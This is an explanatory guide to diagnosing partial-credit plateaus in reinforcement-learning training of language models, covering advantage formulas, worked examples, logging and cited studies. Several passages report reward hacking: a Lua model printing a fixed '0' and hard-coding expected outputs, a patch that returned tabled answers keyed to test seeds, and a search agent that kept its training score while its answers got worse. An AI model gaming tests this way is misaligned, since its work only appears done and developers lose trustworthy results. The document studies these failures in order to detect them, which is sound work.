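# Diagnosing partial-credit plateaus from training curves and rollout statistics

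## What a partial-credit plateau is and what it can be mistaken for

To train a language model with reinforcement learning, a program has the model write many answers to a problem, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use it mostly where software can check the answer, as with a maths problem that has a known solution or code that comes with tests. An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 for a full solution and 0 for anything else. A partial-credit reward also gives some score for a partial solution, for example the fraction of tests that a program passes.

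A partial-credit plateau is a pattern in training runs with partial credit where the average reward rises and levels off while the full-solution rate (the share of answers that earn full credit) stays flat, often near zero. Several different causes produce this pattern, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### How the training loop works

The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one complete output it writes for one problem. For an agent, which acts over many turns, a rollout includes every turn. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) reduces reinforcement learning to a loop: draw a problem, sample outputs from the policy, score them, update the policy, repeat. Several rollouts sampled for the same problem form a rollout group, which commonly has 16 or 32 rollouts.

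The update depends on how each rollout did relative to its group. This relative score is the advantage. Take a group of $N$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, with a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ to prevent division by zero:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

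REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each rollout with the mean of the others and skips the division:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of its rollout and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the advantage's size. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves for GRPO, so if some rollouts in a group have positive advantages, others must have negative ones.

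If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Under an all-or-nothing reward, this happens when all rollouts succeed or all fail. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual diagnostics don't reveal this collapse, because loss and accuracy curves look stable while the updates do nothing.

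### Why developers pay for partial success

Groups in which every rollout fails are common on hard problems. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on a standard set of maths training problems, and fewer than half of the problems produced even one correct rollout in 32 tries. Agents must get a longer chain of steps right. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), an agent must load data, build a model, train it and run it on a test set, and its natural reward is non-zero only if its code completes every step. The paper therefore adds 0.1 to the reward for each stage that the code's printed messages show it has completed.

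Partial credit restores the reward differences within a group that the update needs. The gain can be very large. Clay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one competition maths problem, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Training with an all-or-nothing reward raised the solve rate to 10.2%, while a reward that also gave credit for five intermediate milestones raised it to 92.2%. This was only one problem, though, and the milestones were written specially for it.

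Results on ordinary coding problems are much less impressive. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding the fraction of tests passed with an all-or-nothing reward across three base models. The partial reward sped up early learning in their main GRPO runs but did not reliably improve the final result. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) also raises a doubt in principle about rewarding intermediate steps. Logically correct steps may not correlate with finishing the task, so the policy that scores best on steps need not be the one that finishes most often.

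### An invented example with ten tests

Suppose a coding problem has 10 tests, and the reward is the fraction that a program passes. The policy can write two kinds of program. A safe program handles only the simple inputs and always passes exactly 6 tests. A full attempt tries to solve the whole problem. With probability $p$ it works and passes all 10 tests. Otherwise, a bug breaks most of it and it passes only 2.

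The safe program earns 0.6 every time. The full attempt earns on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8p$$

which exceeds 0.6 only when $p$ is above 0.5. A policy that could solve the problem three times in ten therefore collects more reward by never trying (0.6 against 0.44). If $s$ is the pay for a safe program and $f$ the pay for a failed full attempt, the break-even point is $(s-f)/(1-f)$. It falls when failed attempts keep more of their tests: if the broken program still passed 5, an attempt would be worthwhile from $p = 0.2$.

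The same arithmetic shows up inside a single group. Suppose that three of four rollouts are safe programs and the fourth is a full attempt that fails. The rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation about 0.173. GRPO gives each safe program an advantage of about +0.58 and the failed attempt about −1.73. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, 0.2, gets +0.5 and −1.5.)

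| Fourth rollout | Reward scheme | Rewards | GRPO advantage, safe / full attempt | RLOO advantage, safe / full attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attempt fails | Partial credit | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.13 / −0.40 |
| Full attempt fails | All-or-nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Full attempt works | Partial credit | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 | −0.58 / +1.73 | −0.13 / +0.40 |
| Full attempt works | All-or-nothing | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58 / +1.73 | −0.33 / +1.00 |

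Under partial credit, a failure pushes the policy away from full attempts exactly as strongly as a success pushes it toward them, so in groups like these the pushes balance at $p = 0.5$. The all-or-nothing reward gives a failed attempt the same score as a safe program. A group therefore produces no update unless it contains a success, in which case it pushes toward full attempts, however small $p$ is.

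Getting past the break-even point does not guarantee that full solutions will come to dominate. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of outputs. In the simplest version of their model, each output's score inside the policy grows at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage. Suppose the policy writes the safe program half the time, a perfect program 1% of the time, and something worthless otherwise. The mean reward is 0.31. The perfect program has the larger advantage, 0.69 against 0.29, but the safe program's score grows 21 times as fast because the policy writes it 50 times as often. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best output starts out rare enough, the policy can concentrate on the mediocre one and stay there for an arbitrarily long time. Their proof assumes exact gradients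 and a single prompt, unlike real training, though they saw similar trends with sampled gradients.

The invented example also assumes that an ambitious program with a bug scores below a modest one, which often happens in real groups of rollouts. Li and colleagues describe a brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests before running out of time and outranked a program with a better approach but a logical error. They then examined 392 tasks on which no rollout in the group passed every test, and used another language model to label each failure as close to a correct solution or on the wrong track. In 57.4% of the tasks, at least one rollout on the wrong track had a positive advantage while a nearly correct one had a negative advantage.

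### Five causes of the same curves

A training run covers hundreds or thousands of problems, so one averaged curve can mix several of the causes below.

The example with $p = 0.3$ ends in a settled policy, one that moved toward safe partial answers even though it could have learned full solutions. Shang and colleagues produced something close to this in a real model. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two constraints on the answer, such as starting with a verb, and a reward of 0.5 for each constraint met. When one constraint was noticeably easier at the start, the policy could end up learning only that one, while it could learn both under an all-or-nothing reward. But both rewards tended to work when the constraints were about equally likely to be met at the start, and in some unequal cases the policy learned both constraints quickly with partial credit even where the all-or-nothing reward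 failed.

Once a policy has settled, more steps on the same reward will probably not help and may eliminate the few remaining full attempts, so the reward has to change. In their maths experiment, Clay and colleagues feared that a policy might complete three milestones and stop at a "good enough" reward, so they made the rewards rise from the first milestone (0.05) to the last (0.25). Squaring the pass fraction has a similar effect in the ten-test example. The safe program then gets 0.36 and the failed attempt 0.04, which lowers the break-even point from 0.5 to one third.

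An out-of-reach problem is one that the policy cannot fully solve under its current training. Qu and colleagues call a problem hard when the base model's pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts is a full solution, stays close to zero for a large k. Partial reward can still rise on such a problem. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs in an invented language for sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. On PREPEND, a hard family of these puzzles, the fraction of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, while the full-solution rate stayed at zero. Clay and colleagues saw the same pattern after deliberately training their maths model away from the right answer. The average reward climbed to about 0.6, the highest reward available without the correct answer, and the model never solved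 the problem.

Switching to the all-or-nothing reward can help a policy that has settled for partial credit, but if the problem is out of reach, the switch removes the only training signal. An out-of-reach problem needs a different remedy, such as a larger model or adding the opening lines of a reference solution to the prompt, as Qu and colleagues do. Without one, the compute is better used on other problems. How far a problem is out of reach is a matter of degree. If every rollout in a group of 16 is a full attempt with a 2% chance of success, about 28% of groups contain a success, and the all-or-nothing reward provides some signal. At a 0.1% chance, 1.6% of groups contain one.

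Sometimes an apparent plateau is the early part of a delayed breakthrough, a long stretch with almost no full solutions that ends in an abrupt rise. Some papers call this grokking. Sun and colleagues found one on HAS, another family of the robot puzzles, where the model had failed all 128 attempts at each problem. Training on the fraction of tests passed levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of rollouts solving a puzzle in full, which looks like a typical plateau on a chart. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The full-solution rate stayed under 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

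Anyone who had stopped that run 300 steps after the switch would have grouped HAS with PREPEND. The practical advice is to keep training longer, which takes a lot of compute and may not help. Li and colleagues tried the same kind of switch on ordinary coding problems, with 256 steps of partial credit followed by 512 steps of all-or-nothing reward. Their policy solved 40.6% of test problems on the first try, the same as a policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward from the start.

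The reward at a plateau can also come from gaming the tests. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Lua, a less common programming language. In one experiment they gave a reward of 0.2 to any program that ran without an error but printed the wrong output. Partial-credit reward grew faster than full-credit reward. In many of the rollouts they read, the model presented a "draft" that ignored the problem, for instance by printing a fixed "0". The two models from this experiment fully solved 13.33% and 15.62% of held-out competition problems, compared with 24.76% for the model without partial credit.

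A plateau caused by gaming differs from a settled policy because a program that games the tests, for example by printing "0", does none of the task, while a safe program that passes 6 tests does part of it. Raising the reward for full solutions may not be enough to end a gaming plateau, because the loophole stays open; the tests or the rule for partial credit need repair. Gaming can also hide a plateau when a program passes the whole test suite without solving the task and the log counts it as a full solution. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 bug-fixing runs that had entered a public training set because their patches passed the tests. A language-model review judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes, and further model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, but there were no human labels to check these estimates against.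 One patch recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table.

The remaining possibility is a measurement fault, in which the policy is solving the problem, or could, but the log doesn't show it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 software-repair problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix can fail. In another, the description covers one bug and the tests cover three. With partial credit, a program that did everything in the description could get a steady partial score on such problems and never a full one. The audit covered only problems that a strong model did not reliably solve,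 so the rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, but problems on a plateau are selected in the same way.

The length limit can cause a similar problem. Qu and colleagues warn that a tight limit cuts rollouts off before they finish, which lowers the measured pass@k and makes easy problems look hard. When they measured difficulty, they let rollouts run up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Faults like these have to be fixed in the tests or the limit, and changing the reward or the model won't help. Reading a few dozen failed rollouts alongside the tests they failed takes little time compared with another training run, so it makes sense to do that first.

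## Comparing partial reward with the rate of full solutions

Most training code logs the average reward, because that is what the algorithm tries to raise. With partial credit, very different policies can have the same average. In the ten-test example, an average of 0.6 could mean that every rollout is a safe program, or that half of the rollouts solve the problem and the other half are failed full attempts that pass 2 tests. The full-solution rate is 0% in the first case and 50% in the second, so the simplest check for a plateau is to log that rate as a separate curve.

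Together, the two curves give a third. Let $R$ be the average reward, $F$ the full-solution rate and $m$ the average reward of the rollouts that fall short. If a full solution earns exactly 1, then

$$R = F + (1-F)\,m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{R-F}{1-F}$$

$m$ is 0.6 for the safe policy and 0.2 for the other. On a partial-credit plateau, $m$ rises and levels off while $F$ stays flat. It helps to work out the maximum possible $m$ before training. When the reward is the fraction of 10 tests passed, the maximum is 0.9. Once $m$ reaches its maximum, only more full solutions can raise the average reward.

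### What to record for each rollout

The curves are easy to build if the training code saves one record per rollout. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends saving the output text, the total reward, every component of the reward, a separate correctness score, and a flag for outputs that hit the length limit. The total alone can't reveal that a policy is exploiting the reward, since exploitation raises the total. Verma also saves a version number for the reward code, so that old rollouts can be rescored with a new rule later. If there are too many rollouts to save, a sample of the training rollouts and all of the evaluation rollouts are enough.

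The full-solution check should stay the same for the whole run, even if the training reward changes partway. Otherwise a jump in the full-solution rate may come from a change in the check.

### Held-out problems alongside training batches

Training-batch curves jump around because the problems change at every step. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues drew 4 problems per step and sampled 32 rollouts for each, so each point on their training curves covers only four problems. They trained separate models for five programming languages, and the five curves rose and fell broadly together, which they attribute partly to using the same problem order in every run. A dip in all five curves at once probably reflects a hard batch.

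A fixed held-out set avoids this and also tests whether the policy can solve problems it hasn't trained on. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues set aside 105 problems, 100 drawn at random and 5 chosen because they were much easier than average, such as adding two integers. The easy problems were included to show whether a model could solve anything in a given language. A model that always solved only those five would score 4.8%, so a model can have a small positive solve rate on such a set without solving any problem of ordinary difficulty.

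Sampling settings can shift the level of a curve. The same team trained at a temperature (the setting that controls randomness in sampling) of 0.7 and evaluated at 0.2, so the two curves can be compared in direction but not in height. The held-out set also has to be large enough. Verma first picked checkpoints using about 36 questions per benchmark, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way for a score near 50%. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA with that small set and 55.6% with 500 questions, where the margin is 4.4 points. A later run on 500 questions gave 44.0%, and Verma leaves the difference between the two larger runs unexplained. Sampling error can't easily account for a gap that size, so something in the evaluation set-up probably changed.

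A short flat stretch is weak evidence of a plateau. In Verma's runs, the training curves lagged the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, though Verma warns that the lag must be measured again for each setup.

### Splitting problems by how often the base model solves them

An average over a mixed set of problems can rise even when performance on some of them isn't improving. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard. Training raises the full-solution rate from 40% to 90% on the easy half and leaves it at zero on the hard half. The overall rate rises from 20% to 45%, so its curve doesn't show the plateau on the hard problems.

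The remedy is to sample the base model on every held-out problem before training, say 32 times, and sort the problems into fixed bands by the number of full solutions (none, a few, or many). Each band gets its own curves for partial reward and the rate of full solutions. Some problems land in the "none" band by chance. A problem that the base model solves 2% of the time has a 52% chance of showing no success in 32 tries. If the trained policy later solves it once or twice, the band seems to have improved even if the true solve rate is still 2%. Drawing fresh samples from the base model for the starting point of each curve fixes this.

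The base model's success rate is a good variable to split on because it strongly affects what training can do. Clay and colleagues trained four small models to produce one exact movie quote. Under the all-or-nothing scheme, an output earned 1 for the exact quote, slightly less for the quote with extra text, and 0 otherwise. Under the partial-credit scheme, the reward depended on the minimum number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the quote. They estimated each model's success rate from 10,000 samples before and after training.

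| Model | Before training | After all-or-nothing reward | After edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | above 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Partial credit made a large difference only in the middle of this range. The model that started at 3.52% learned without it, although it showed no visible progress for about 40 steps before its reward rose sharply. The largest model never produced the quote and learned nothing under either reward. Averaging the four rows would have hidden these differences. Each row is a different model, though, so the starting rate isn't the only thing that varies.

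### Rollout groups with no full solution

The next number to log is the share of rollout groups that contain no full solution. With partial credit, these groups still contribute to the update, but only by favouring some failures over others. The share therefore measures how much of the training is driven by partial credit alone.

The gap between partial reward and the rate of full solutions can be very large early in training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, sampled Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on several long agent tasks and found that 96.5% of rollouts failed and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Human annotators and a language model examined the individual actions in the failed rollouts and found that 72.2% of those actions carried a useful signal, such as a valid step or measurable progress. Zhang and colleagues use this to argue for rewarding single actions. In groups with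 no success, their method sets the advantage for the whole rollout to zero, and the model learns mainly from rewards for individual steps.

The share of groups with no full solution also shows how unevenly the successes are spread. If every problem had the same chance $F$ of a full solution, a group of $N$ rollouts would contain none with probability $(1-F)^N$. Real shares are usually higher because successes cluster on a few problems. For example, with an overall rate of 5% and groups of 16, 44% of groups would have no success if every problem were equally likely to be solved. If the policy instead solves one problem in ten half of the time and never solves the rest, the overall rate is the same, but 90% of groups have no success. The first policy can learn from full solutions on most problems, but the second can do so on only one in ten.

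The share of groups in which every rollout earned the same reward is a related statistic, and it works well as a warning when the reward is all-or-nothing. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model training on hard competition maths with 8 rollouts per problem. In about 70% of the steps the reward and the loss were both exactly zero, and Verma had drafted the order to stop the run. In the remaining steps the average reward was 0.48, so the model was learning from those. Partial credit makes identical rewards rarer without making full solutions more common, so this statistic can stay low on a plateau. With partial credit, it is better to count the groups without a full solution.

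### How much a zero proves

A logged full-solution rate of 0% doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, then $n$ independent rollouts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no success satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

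| Rollouts, all failed | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

(For the smallest samples the table gives the exact value, which is a little below $3/n$.)

The 2.3% limit after 128 failures is high enough to matter. As the previous section showed, a 2% success rate puts at least one success in about 28% of groups of 16, which gives even an all-or-nothing reward some signal. Sun and colleagues' model failed all 128 attempts at each HAS puzzle before training and still learned to solve nearly all of them.

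Suppose the 128 failures are pooled from 16 rollouts on each of 8 problems. The average rate across the 8 problems is then probably below 2.3%, but one of them could have a true rate of 17%. Supporting a claim about one problem requires many rollouts on that problem.

### Paying for any program that runs

Separate curves for the partial and the full reward helped to expose the gaming in the Lua experiment by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, who paid 0.2 for any program that ran but gave the wrong output. The break-even arithmetic for this reward explains the appeal of printing "0". Let $p$ be the chance that a genuine attempt solves the problem, and $q$ the chance that a failed attempt at least runs. A genuine attempt earns $p + 0.2(1-p)q$ on average, and printing "0" always earns 0.2. Printing "0" pays better when

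$$p < \frac{0.2\,(1-q)}{1-0.2\,q}$$

If failed attempts never crash, $q$ is 1 and there is no reason to cheat. If half of them crash, printing "0" is the better choice on every problem the policy solves less than 11% of the time. Before training, the model solved about 11% of the Lua problems in LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark of competition problems, so it presumably faced many problems below that threshold. The same team also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests shown in the prompt, and reports that the models were very likely to exploit that too, for example by writing the expected answers into the program.

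The final models were tested on the held-out Codeforces problems and on LiveCodeBench. The table also includes two repeat runs from an appendix. Both used the same group size and temperature as the control run.

| Runs | LiveCodeBench, Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Control run, all-or-nothing reward | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| Repeats with the control's settings | 19.87%, 21.58% | not reported |
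| Partial credit of 0.2 | 18.57%, 20.16% | 13.33%, 15.62% |

The LiveCodeBench gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The control run's 23.00% is the highest score among the 16 all-or-nothing runs in the appendix, which cover several settings and score as low as 19.40%. One partial-credit run scores below all 16, and the other falls within their range. The partial-credit runs score about 2 points below the average of the three runs with matching settings, compared with 3.6 points below the control alone. According to the appendix, the team tried out hyperparameters on "a previous version" of the training data, and it is unclear whether the repeat runs used that version or the final one. If they used the older data, part of the spread could come from the data rather than from chance.

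The gap on the held-out Codeforces problems is 9 to 11 points, far more than the spread between repeats on the other benchmark. The size of the effect is uncertain because the set has only 105 problems and the team didn't report repeats on it. But two partial-credit runs scored well below the control, and the rollouts show a mechanism that would produce the drop. The gap may be larger here because these problems come from the same source as the training data, so printing "0" would carry over more easily. This is a reason to hold out some problems from the training source even when an outside benchmark is available.

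### A search agent whose score held up while its answers got worse

The comparison is useful outside code as well. Verma trained Qwen3-4B to answer factual questions by calling a tool that searches Wikipedia. The main part of the reward was F1, a measure of word overlap. It combines precision $P$, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall $Q$, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

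$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

If the reference is "1912" and the agent answers "in April 1912", precision is one third, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.5. Exact match, which gives no partial credit, scores this answer 0. The training reward was a weighted sum of F1, a bonus for answers that the retrieved text supported, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. The agent could therefore earn the bonus and avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong.

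At step 500 the agent's exact-match rate on held-out questions averaged about 26.8% across benchmarks. By step 1,000 it had dropped to 19.9%, while the training score was about 0.50. The agent was doing well on the habits that the extra reward terms encouraged, with support from the retrieved text near 88% by Verma's measure and about one search per question.

This case is limited evidence because it is one run, and the chapter about it gives no sample size for the two exact-match figures. If they came from Verma's small evaluations, with 36 questions on each of six benchmarks, a drop of 6.9 points is only about 1.7 standard errors. With 500 questions per benchmark, it would be more than six. The 0.50 is also ambiguous. An early chapter describes it as an F1 reward, but later chapters make it the sum of all five parts, so it is unclear whether word overlap held steady or the other terms kept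 the total up. Separate curves for the five parts would have shown which happened.

At step 1,302 the run collapsed, and outputs grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse came back at step 1,416, so the limit wasn't the only cause. This doesn't prove that the reward was the cause. Better evidence comes from a comparison in which the four extra terms were scaled by the answer's correctness. A run without this scaling kept training but got worse results.

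### When a higher partial reward brings more full solutions

In both cases the policy earned partial credit in a way that didn't lead to full solutions. The theory of imperfect rewards by Shang and colleagues helps predict when this will happen. They compare the reward used in training (here, partial credit) with the true reward (here, a full solution) and ask which differences do harm.

Many differences are harmless. Training generally doesn't make an over-rewarded answer more likely if its reward is below the policy's initial average reward. An answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect, whatever its reward. The harmful partial answers are those that are already common and get more than the average reward. Training therefore favors printing "0" for a reward of 0.2 only on problems where the policy's average reward is below 0.2. So this kind of gaming should show up first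 in the hardest bands, which is another reason to plot them separately.

The simplest version of their model also gives an exact condition for the full-solution rate to rise. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of output $y$ and $A(y)$ for its advantage, so that its score grows at the rate $\pi(y)A(y)$. If one output is the full solution and has probability $F$, it follows that

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = F\left(F A_{\text{full}} - \sum_y \pi(y)^2 A(y)\right)$$

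The first term in the bracket is how fast the full solution's score grows. The sum is the average growth rate of all the scores, weighted by probability. The full-solution rate rises only if the full solution's score grows faster than that average.

The policy from the previous section writes the safe program half of the time and the perfect program 1% of the time. If the rest of the probability is spread thinly over many worthless programs, the perfect program's score grows at $0.01 \times 0.69 = 0.0069$. The average growth across programs, weighted by probability, is about $0.5^2 \times 0.29 = 0.0725$, nearly all of it from the safe program. Because the perfect program's score grows more slowly than the average, the full-solution rate falls from the first step, even as the average reward goes up. If the safe program still has half of the probability, the perfect program needs a probability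 of a little over 9% at the start for its rate to rise immediately.

The least realistic feature of this version is that it treats all outputs as unrelated. In the more general model, a rise in one output's score also raises the scores of similar outputs, so partial credit can raise the scores of full solutions if the partial answers share enough with them. Rewarding a correct intermediate step in a maths solution probably makes the full solution more likely, because the step is part of it, but rewarding a program that prints "0" probably helps much less, because it has almost nothing in common with a working program.

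### One reward, two starting points

Whether partial credit leads to full solutions can depend on the starting model, even with the same problem and reward. Clay and colleagues tested this on a competition problem that asks for the number of integer pairs $(x, y)$ between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. One factor is zero for 67 pairs and the other for 51, but both counts include $(0,0)$, so the answer is $67 + 51 - 1 = 117$.

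The partial reward gave up to 0.6 for five milestones, the last of which was subtracting the double-counted pair. A 32-billion-parameter model judged which milestones each rollout had reached. An answer of 118, a near miss, also received 0.6, and the correct answer, 117, received 1. Rollouts lost 0.3 for looping without reaching the answer and 0.5 for not using the required answer format.

The experiment started from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the unmodified model, one fine-tuned toward the correct answer, and one fine-tuned away from it until it stopped producing that answer. Each solve rate was estimated from 128 samples.

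| Starting model | Before training | After all-or-nothing reward | After partial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned toward the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unmodified model's gain under the all-or-nothing reward is only about two standard errors with samples this small, but its gain under the partial reward is clear.

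Comparing partial reward with the full-solution rate can detect a plateau but reveals little about its cause. The suppressed model in the bottom row levelled off at an average reward of about 0.6 with no full solutions, as did the safe policy in the ten-test example. The comparison can't tell them apart, even though lower rewards for partial work would probably help the safe policy and hurt the suppressed model.

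More evaluation samples would help only a little. Zero successes in 128 samples is still consistent with a true rate of 2.3%, not far below the 3.92% from which the unmodified model reached 92.2%. The rollouts are more informative. An average reward near 0.6 with no correct answers means that, if the judge was reliable, nearly every rollout either reached all five milestones or answered 118. The suppressed model was working through the whole problem and missing the last number, while the safe policy never attempts the whole problem.

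## Counting attempts at complete solutions

Counting attempts at the whole problem separates the safe policy, which makes none, from the suppressed maths model. The attempt rate $a$ is the share of rollouts that try to solve the whole problem, whether or not they succeed. Success per attempt, $s$, is the share of those attempts that earn full credit. Every full solution counts as an attempt, so the full-solution rate is

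$$F = a \times s$$

In the ten-test example with $p = 0.1$, a full attempt succeeds one time in ten and earns 0.28 on average, while a safe program earns 0.6, so training pushes the policy toward safe programs. When half of the rollouts are full attempts, the mean reward is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.28 = 0.44$ and the full-solution rate is 5%. Once the attempt rate has fallen to 5%, the mean reward has risen to 0.58 and the full-solution rate has dropped to 0.5%. Success per attempt is 10% at both points, so the full-solution rate dropped only because the policy makes fewer full attempts.

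The fall also makes it harder to rescue the run later. At a full-solution rate of 5%, about 56% of groups of 16 contain a success, which gives training with an all-or-nothing reward plenty of successes to learn from. At 0.5%, fewer than 8% of groups contain one.

When a problem is out of reach, the attempt rate can hold steady while success per attempt stays near zero. Suppose an attempt succeeds once in 1,000 tries and a failed attempt passes 6 tests, the same number as the safe program. Attempts then earn almost the same average reward as the safe program, so the attempt rate stays near 50% and the full-solution rate near 0.05%.

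The attempt rate stays steady there only because failed attempts receive as much reward as safe programs. If a failed attempt passes 2 tests, the attempt rate falls on an out-of-reach problem too, and faster than before. A falling attempt rate therefore shows that the policy is moving toward safe answers, but not that full solutions were within reach. Testing that requires measuring success per attempt before the fall, while there are still enough attempts. If none of 1,000 rollouts succeeds, the upper limit on success per attempt is about 0.6% at an attempt rate of 50%, but 5.8% at an attempt rate of 5%, because there are only 50 attempts.

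Both factors should be computed separately for each difficulty band. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with 50% success per attempt, and half are hard, with 2%. If the policy attempts everything, the pooled success per attempt is 26%. If it then attempts all of the easy problems but only a tenth of the hard ones, the pooled figure rises to about 46%, although the policy hasn't improved at anything.

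### The missing attempt-rate curve

No published study appears to log the attempt rate over a training run with partial credit, so the argument above rests on arithmetic and related evidence.

The closest evidence is a simulation by Shang and colleagues of a simplified policy whose best output earns 1, a mediocre output 0.8 and every other output −1. The policy first concentrated its probability on the mediocre output and stalled there, and the stall lasted longer when the best output started with a lower probability. When they cut the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best output. In the proof described earlier, the best output's probability also keeps falling until the mediocre output has nearly all the probability. If the mediocre output represents the safe program, this corresponds to a falling rate of attempts at complete solutions.

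They also plotted how often Qwen3-1.7B met each of its two constraints during training, which is the nearest thing to an attempt-rate curve from a real model. But that rate depends on both how often the model tries and how often its attempts succeed, so a flat curve for the harder constraint could mean that the model had stopped trying or that it kept trying and failing.

### Reading samples

Attempts have to be defined by the output, since nobody can observe what a policy was trying to do. A workable rule for code is to count a program as an attempt if it contains a method meant to handle every input the problem allows, even if the method is buggy or too slow. A brute-force search that would eventually give the right answer counts, but a program that returns a fixed answer for large inputs does not.

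Reading 50 rollouts from each of two checkpoints is enough to tell an attempt rate of 50% from one of 5%, but not from one of 40%, because the difference between two such samples has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The person reading them should not know which checkpoint each rollout came from, since someone who expects a decline will tend to find one.

The main difficulty is that incomplete programs can look complete. A program can define all the right functions but have one of them return a constant. Other programs are openly incomplete, like the Lua "drafts" that printed "0", but the reward doesn't reflect this. An automatic check can catch the crudest cases by running each program on several inputs with different correct answers and checking whether its output changes. This misses programs that handle small inputs properly and guess on the rest, so a person still has to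 read some of the code.

### Using a judge model

A judge model can label far more rollouts than a person can read, and the labelling study by Li and colleagues shows how to set one up. The 392 failed groups came from an early checkpoint of a run that rewarded the fraction of tests passed. For each task, Li and colleagues sampled programs from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, until one passed. They dropped tasks where none did, so the study leaves out the hardest problems.

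DeepSeek-R1 then judged failed rollouts one at a time, given the problem, the correct program and the rollout's pass rate. It assigned each failure one of eight reasons, including a near-miss bug, a different core algorithm, a heuristic fitted to the tests, an inefficient method, a misread problem and an incomplete solution. It also classified the fix needed as a small patch, moderate changes or a rewrite.

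Li and colleagues classed a program as on the wrong track if it used a different core algorithm, a heuristic fitted to the tests, or an inefficient method. In 318 of the 392 tasks, the group contained both a nearly correct program and one on the wrong track. In 116 of those 318 tasks (36.5%), the best-scoring wrong-track program passed more tests than the best nearly correct one. The 57.4% given earlier for updates that favour a wrong-track rollout over a nearly correct one covers all 392 tasks.

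In the other 63.5% of the mixed tasks, the best nearly correct program scored at least as high, so the pass rate gives some information about how close a program is to a solution. The criterion for the second share is loose, because a group of 16 counts even if only one rollout of each kind is on the wrong side of the group average.

Li and colleagues also repeated the labelling with other prompts and with a second judge, GPT-5.4. The table gives five of their eight combinations.

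| Judge and prompt | Tasks with both kinds | Wrong-track program scored highest (share of tasks with both kinds) | Update favoured wrong track over nearly correct (share of 392) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, original prompt | 318 | 36.5% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, pass rate hidden | 270 | 37.4% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, stricter rules | 211 | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4, original prompt | 212 | 28.8% | 23.0% |
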